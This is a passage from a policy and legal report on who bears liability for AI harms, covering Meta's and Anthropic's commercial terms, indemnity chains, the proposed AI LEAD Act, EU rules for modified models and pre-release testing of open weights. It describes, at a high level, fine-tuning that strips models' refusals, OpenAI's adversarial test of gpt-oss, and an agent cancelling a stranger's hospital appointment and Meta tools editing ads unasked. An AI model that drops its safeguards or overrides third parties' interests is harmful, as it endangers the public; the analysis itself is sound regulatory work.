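On 9 November 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright warned that one of the biggest AI companies now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The company is almost certainly Meta. *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, in the National Law Review, quotes the same words from terms that took effect on 30 October. Under those terms, customers also "assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and the resulting content.

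The clause covers AI features in Meta's own products, such as tools that translate an advertisement or generate new pictures for it. Meta both trains the model and builds the tool, and the advertiser is at most the deployer. The clause therefore has less to do with other firms' agents than Dickinson Wright's warning suggests.

The clause is unusually harsh in another way. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, relays Adweek's finding that the clause covers features Meta switches on itself. Earlier wording made advertisers responsible for the output of tools they had chosen to use. Agencies told Adweek that Meta's tools had changed live advertisements without anyone asking, and at least one agency withdrew advertisements to remove the changes. The best reason to hold a deployer responsible is that it chooses the tools and permissions, and that reason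 doesn't apply to an advertiser that never turned the tool on.

Meta's separate Business AI Terms cover "Business Agents", which can answer a shop's customers on WhatsApp and are closer to what this report means by agents. According to National Law Review, the shop must indemnify Meta against claims arising from its use of such an agent. If the agent misstates the refund policy, the shop may have to compensate the customer and pay Meta's legal costs.

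### Human review under Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that it applies to firms using the API, to firms that get Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and to the people who use their products. If Claude may influence somebody's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to essential services, a qualified person must oversee its use, and the firm must disclose that AI was involved. The reviewer needs the authority to change Claude's recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*

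A hospital appointment would probably count as a high-risk use, unlike a pilates booking. If an agent handles 2,000 appointments a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, or at least four full-time people. A builder will therefore be tempted to leave the reviewer out or have one person approve everything without reading it.

A firm that connects Claude to hardware whose autonomous actions could injure someone must also follow Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. Hindustan Times reports that a qualified person must observe the actions and be able to stop them. A warehouse robot therefore needs an operator who can see it and reach a working stop control, not just someone who reviews its logs later.

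Both rules sensibly put the check with the firm that can see the patient or the robot. A builder that leaves out the required reviewer breaks the usage policy, and its uncapped indemnity to Anthropic then covers an outsider's claim over that use.

### Rules that builders must pass on

A builder also has to answer for its own customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required builders to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their customers followed the usage policy. The current terms allow customers and their users to use the service only in compliance with the policy, so a builder may be in breach even if it made reasonable efforts to prevent a violation. A builder must also tell its users to check the model's factual claims. A version of Meta's Llama API terms recorded by ConductAtlas similarly requires builders to bind their users to the rules and take responsibility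 for those users' compliance.

A careful builder will write matching duties into its contracts with deployers. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* describes how Splunk, a software company, does this for its agent features. Splunk's customers must review and approve the AI's actions, and apparently must indemnify Splunk if they misconfigure the features or skip the required oversight. Splunk apparently remains liable for defects in the features themselves. This division is fairer than Meta's because each company pays for what it controls.

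If every firm in the chain passes on as much responsibility as it can, most of the risk ends up with the last firm. That firm may be a clinic or a shop that cannot test the model and has no influence over the contract terms.

### What a contract can't change

An injured person who never accepted these terms isn't bound by them, so a developer she sues can't enforce a liability cap or arbitration clause against her.

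Some laws also override what the companies agreed. California's Civil Code (section 1668) makes it unlawful to contract out of responsibility for one's own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the section also prevents companies from limiting damages for wilful injury. The rule matters because California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe.

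In Britain, EM Law (2026) advises that disclaimers between businesses must be highly specific to pass the reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A clause that warned of a particular weakness in a model would be more likely to pass than one that disclaimed everything. A British builder using Anthropic's terms might first have to argue that the Act applies, because those terms specify Irish law.

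The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 American states, also lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions with an automated system if it gave them no chance to correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a seller can't remove this right by making customers responsible for its agent's mistakes. The right doesn't help anyone who was not part of the transaction.

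A deployer also doesn't learn what the developer has withheld by signing a contract. A hospital may agree to judge whether a model suits its purpose, but it can't allow for the model's tendency to cancel strangers' appointments if only the developer has seen the test results. The agreement doesn't show that the hospital knew of the danger, so it would be weak evidence for a developer that claimed, as the supplier did in *Webb*, that its buyer was well informed. Developers that want deployers to bear this risk should have to disclose it first.

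### One claim through the chain

Suppose a Californian company builds and runs an agent on Claude that looks for earlier hospital appointments for its customers. The company has paid Anthropic $50,000 in the past year. The agent cancels a stranger's appointment to free a slot, and she becomes seriously ill. She sues both companies. The jury awards her $1 million and puts 40% of the fault on Anthropic and 60% on the builder. For simplicity, assume she can collect the whole sum from either company.

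She receives $1 million whatever the contract provides. How much of that each company ends up paying depends heavily on the facts. The table leaves out legal costs.

| Situation | Anthropic finally pays | Builder finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The builder followed the usage policy, and each company paid the patient its own share | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| The builder followed the policy but paid the patient everything, and the cap limits what it can recover | $50,000 | $950,000 |
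| The builder had no qualified reviewer, and its indemnity covers the whole claim | $0 | $1 million |
| The builder had no qualified reviewer, but Anthropic had fraudulently hidden the model's tendency | $400,000 | $600,000 |

If the cap applies, the builder loses $350,000 because the patient happened to collect from it first. The builder would argue that its right to have Anthropic share the damages comes from general law, not the contract. Anthropic would reply that the cap covers any damages related to the terms, including damages for negligence.

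The builder could also dispute the $1 million result. California courts usually expect clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence, and the indemnity doesn't mention Anthropic's own negligence. But Anthropic could argue that the clause makes exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct and violations of law but not for ordinary negligence. Courts often interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them, but under these terms neither party counts as the author.

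The builder would have trouble proving fraud, because keeping quiet about a test result isn't always fraudulent. The builder would generally have to show that Anthropic misled it or had a duty to disclose the result.

Even a valid indemnity protects the developer only up to what the builder can pay. If the builder had $200,000 left and no insurance, Anthropic would have to pay the patient the other $800,000. A developer that relies on indemnities from small companies should therefore require those companies to carry insurance, especially for medical uses.

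### The AI LEAD Act's limit on waivers

The proposed AI LEAD Act would make some of these clauses unenforceable. Under the text that the U.S. Senate published, a developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the product causes. Individuals and attorneys general could sue over such clauses. The same limits would apply to deployers' terms and conditions for their own customers.

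The bill doesn't define an unreasonable limit. A $50,000 cap on a $400,000 share of the damages would be easy to challenge, while a court might uphold a cap that a large bank had negotiated and insured against. The ban on waiving rights isn't restricted to unreasonable waivers, so it would probably void the clause in which Anthropic's customers give up jury trials and class actions.

The effect on indemnities is less clear. A developer could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit its liability, because the victim can still collect from the developer. But the builder would then have to pay the developer's whole share, which is worse for the builder than a cap on the developer's liability. Congress could close this gap by banning indemnities that cover the developer's own fault.

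The bill would also entitle a deployer that had to pay in place of an insolvent developer, or one beyond the court's reach, to an indemnity from that developer, including for legal fees. The deployer could seldom collect much from such a company.

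## Do the duties survive when the model is modified or its weights are published?

Contracts work best when the developer knows its customer and can cut off access. A developer loses both advantages when a firm downloads its model's weights, and even a firm that uses an API can often change how the model behaves. If the changed model causes harm, the developer will argue that this is no longer the model it tested. The strength of that argument depends on what the firm changed and whether the developer should have expected the change.

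### From a new prompt to missing safeguards

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts new prompts, tools and scaffolds as modifications to a model, along with retraining. The table ranks the main changes roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Change | Effect on what the model can do | What the developer could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt or standing instructions | Brings out abilities the model already has | Nearly everything except the exact wording |
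| New tool or data source | Lets the agent act in more places | Common tools such as browsers, but not a clinic's own software |
| New scaffold | Can raise results sharply | That results will rise, but not by how much |
| Fine-tuning for a lawful task | Improves the model at that task, and may weaken safeguards by accident | The common tasks and the risk to safeguards |
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous task | May add ability, depending on the model and the data | That somebody will try it, if the weights are public |
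| Removing safeguards | Adds little ability, but opens existing dangerous abilities to anyone | Almost certain for a popular open-weight model |

Removing the refusals trained into a model is the most drastic change and one of the easiest to foresee. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models. A developer that publishes weights should assume that somebody will soon do the same with its model.

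Hosting a model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Developers that sell fine-tuning through an API can inspect the training data, but Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which Halawi and others secretly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. They also cite Qi and others, who found that harmless, commonly used training data can weaken safeguards. A clinic could unknowingly make its agent less safe by training it on old appointment letters.

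### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

A legislature could put duties directly on the firms that modify models. A regulator could then stop a firm that had made a model dangerous, and honest firms would know what they had to do. But the law would cover a large and varied group. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face site alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would cost small firms the most, and a firm with only API access might not be able to tell whether it had damaged a safeguard.

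Placing the duties on the original developer would keep the number of regulated companies small. The developer might have to test likely modifications, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch what they train on and leave a safety margin for changes it can't predict. But the regulator might have no power over a modifier that ignored the developer's rules. Developers might also forbid useful changes or store more customer data than they need. A company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

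The lightest approach is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. It needs few new rules, and liability law can deal with dangers that legislators didn't think to list. But many small modifiers would ignore the guidance, and a court can't order compensation until somebody has suffered harm and gathered enough evidence to sue.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, requiring original developers to account for modification, and perhaps later placing some duties on a few modifiers. The rules they sketch would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to believe it might have created an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

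These rules would normally not cover a booking company that fine-tunes a model on past reservations, but they would cover a security company that trains the same model on software flaws and sees its hacking scores jump. This division is sensible, but it depends on what a firm knows, and the clinic that damaged its safeguards by accident has no reason to suspect a problem if it never repeats the safety tests. The developer could supply a short test for modifiers to run after fine-tuning, and the law could treat a firm that skipped it as knowing what the test would have shown.

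Narrow duties also fit the evidence. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and takes on a developer's duties, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its documentation need only cover the modification, including any new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

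The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Modifier becomes the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, tool or scaffold | None for training | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% | No |
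| Fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | 5% | No |
| Further training on 7 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 35% | Yes |

Because the number of parameters stays the same, a modifier exceeds the threshold only when it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. Very few builders of booking agents will do that. The Commission's draft would have covered many more firms. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives the draft's threshold as about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a firm would reach by training this model on only 5 billion tokens.

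If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission normally uses 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP as the minimum compute for those classes, so the substitute threshold is usually no higher than the true one, and a modifier gains nothing by not knowing the developer's figure.

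The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Does compute track danger?

The threshold of a third of the original compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Suppose one firm uses 10²³ FLOP to modify a small model whose training took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and another uses the same amount to modify the large model in the table. The first firm becomes a provider because it used 42% of the original compute. The second does not, because it used less than 1%, although its model is probably more dangerous.

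Cheap changes can also have large effects. Williams and colleagues describe research by Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the gains from techniques applied after training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Scaffolds need no training compute, yet changing the scaffold greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's puzzle games.

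Even a rich attacker could stay below the one-third line. Suppose an attacker spends $2 million on chips that each cost $2 an hour and perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per hour. That buys 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12% of the compute used to train the large model. Reaching a third would cost nearly $6 million, far more than removing a model's refusals costs.

The rule is better suited to deciding who should write documentation, because a firm that has done so much of a model's training knows things about it that the original developer doesn't. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the developer should allow for smaller and more predictable changes in its own assessment.

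### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts developers of many open models from some duties. These developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare documentation for builders or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of each model's training data.

The European Commission says that to qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without charge, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence that allowed only research would not qualify, nor would one that required large companies to pay. Under the guidelines, the information on use includes the model's capabilities and limitations. A builder can therefore expect some public information about the model's weaknesses, although it loses its right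 to documentation written for builders.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, and its developer also has the extra duties under Article 55. Testing the model and reducing its risks before release still make sense, but some of the other duties work badly once the weights are published. The developer has to track incidents that it may never hear about, and protecting the weights from theft achieves nothing when anyone can download them.

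Developers can sometimes avoid the Act by keeping their model out of the EU. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer stays responsible for a model inside another firm's product unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If a builder then puts the excluded model into a product for Europeans anyway, the guidelines treat the builder as the model's provider. A small firm could then owe tests it lacks the money and staff to run, so it should read the licence before downloading the weights.

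### A model bill based on foreseeability

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, proposed a different test in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026), a draft bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would treat the developer of a highly capable model as its manufacturer under product liability law, unless the developer proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm.

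An alteration is substantial only if it materially changes the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update. Routine fine-tuning, new prompts and uses that fit the developer's documentation don't count, and neither does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

| Change by another firm | EU one-third rule | Model bill |
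|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of past bookings | The firm does not become the model's provider | The developer remains the manufacturer |
| Removing safeguards from published weights | The firm does not become the model's provider | The developer almost certainly remains the manufacturer |
| Adding an ability nobody expected, with half the original compute | The firm becomes the provider of the modified model | The firm is the manufacturer for harm that the change causes |

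The EU's test determines who owes duties to a regulator, while the bill's test determines whom a victim can sue. When someone removes a model's safeguards, the bill's test is better because it depends on what the developer could expect. Ordinary law treats an intervening act similarly.

 

The victim would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the harm. Courts would consider, among other things, whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and whether a developer that might release the weights had tested for this. Developers would have to keep their test records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would also void contracts that make a builder indemnify the developer for this liability.

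The exception's weak point is the phrase "should have known the release would enable". Developers know that published weights can be changed in almost any way, so a court could read the phrase to cover every modification of an open model, however unusual. The model's developer could then almost never use the exception. A fairer version would cover only the changes that a careful developer would have found by testing what a skilled attacker with a realistic budget could do.

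### Why the work moves before publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor or recall the copies. If Andrew Bird had run OpenClaw on an open model at home, the model's developer could not have seen the agent cancel a stranger's booking or stopped it from doing so again. Under the principle that responsibility follows control, the developer therefore has a heavier duty before publication and a lighter one afterwards.

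The developer has to test the models that people could make from its weights, as well as the one it publishes. It also needs a wider safety margin than it would for a hosted model, because it can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. It could first host the model for a few months, study how agents built on it fail, and publish the weights only if the results are good. Hosting wouldn't reveal what people can do by fine-tuning, but it would expose many of the accidents.

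### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

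They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises in which it had to break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

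The biology training helped substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with web browsing.

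The hacking training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither the gpt-oss versions nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that other open models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish.

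The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training and so probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. But the researchers used fairly simple scaffolds and small sets of training data, and they acknowledged that a better effort might have brought out more capability. The hacking result is an especially poor guide to newer models, because agents have since become much better at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. A developer in late 2026 can still use the method, but not as evidence that a newer model would produce the same result.

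One modest attempt to build safety into the weights themselves had no clear effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not done this. Removing much more of the material might work better.

### Open releases in 2026

Meta returned to open models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters and lists personal assistants and setups like OpenClaw among its intended uses. Meta could therefore have foreseen that someone might put Glimmer into an agent like Bird's.

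Glimmer shows another weakness of compute thresholds. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of Glimmer's size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, not counting any compute the larger model used to produce training material.

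Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised at the same time to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks. Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed but had published a long safety report on it. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers tests for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the decision to launch, and the security of the weights.

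A report like this is a good start, but it can't justify publishing the weights of a later version, because any filters on Meta's servers wouldn't cover a downloaded copy. Before publication, Meta should repeat the dangerous-capability tests on a copy its own staff have fine-tuned to be as harmful as possible. It should report the budget, scaffold and results so that builders and regulators can judge how hard it tried to make the model harmful.

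Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. This could be a stronger check than an internal group that only advises, although setting the criteria is different from deciding whether a particular model meets them.

Outsiders can do some of the checking, since anyone with enough computing power can test published weights without the developer's permission. Governments are willing to examine such models, as the British and American institutes did in their joint study of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. But a test after publication can only warn people about a danger.

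The EU's Code of Practice already has a rule that tests should match what a realistic wrongdoer could achieve. Such a person can fine-tune published weights, so a signatory ought to run something like OpenAI's test on any open model with systemic risk.

### The case for openness and the reply

Open models have advantages for firms that build agents. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. It can test the model with the safeguards off, keep complete logs, and stay on one version as long as it likes, so an unexpected update can't change how its agent behaves. Dries Buytaert adds on dri.es that rules only the largest laboratories can meet could leave other organisations dependent on systems they can't inspect.

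Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publication would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger. If people could get an equally capable model from another country, a ban would fail the second condition. In Nolan's summary, Zuckerberg makes a related complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Meta gains commercially if legislators agree, but an American ban still can't remove a Chinese model from the internet.

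In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed his threshold for catastrophic harm, but he thought it was only a matter of time. His conditions are reasonable for a government ban. They are too lenient for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because most of the evidence would come from tests that only the developer can run before release. If the developer tested badly, the government would have little evidence to act on.

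Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a large rise in risk that builds up in small steps, as Wallace and colleagues recognised. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 80 and the best open model scores 60. If each new release is 4 points better than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after five releases the best open model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

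Most models fall well short of such a threshold, and their developers should be free to publish them after ordinary testing and with honest documentation. For a model close to the threshold, the developer should have to show that the model would be acceptably safe even after a skilled attacker modified it. If the developer can't show this, it should keep the weights private and offer the model through an API, where it can still correct a mistake.
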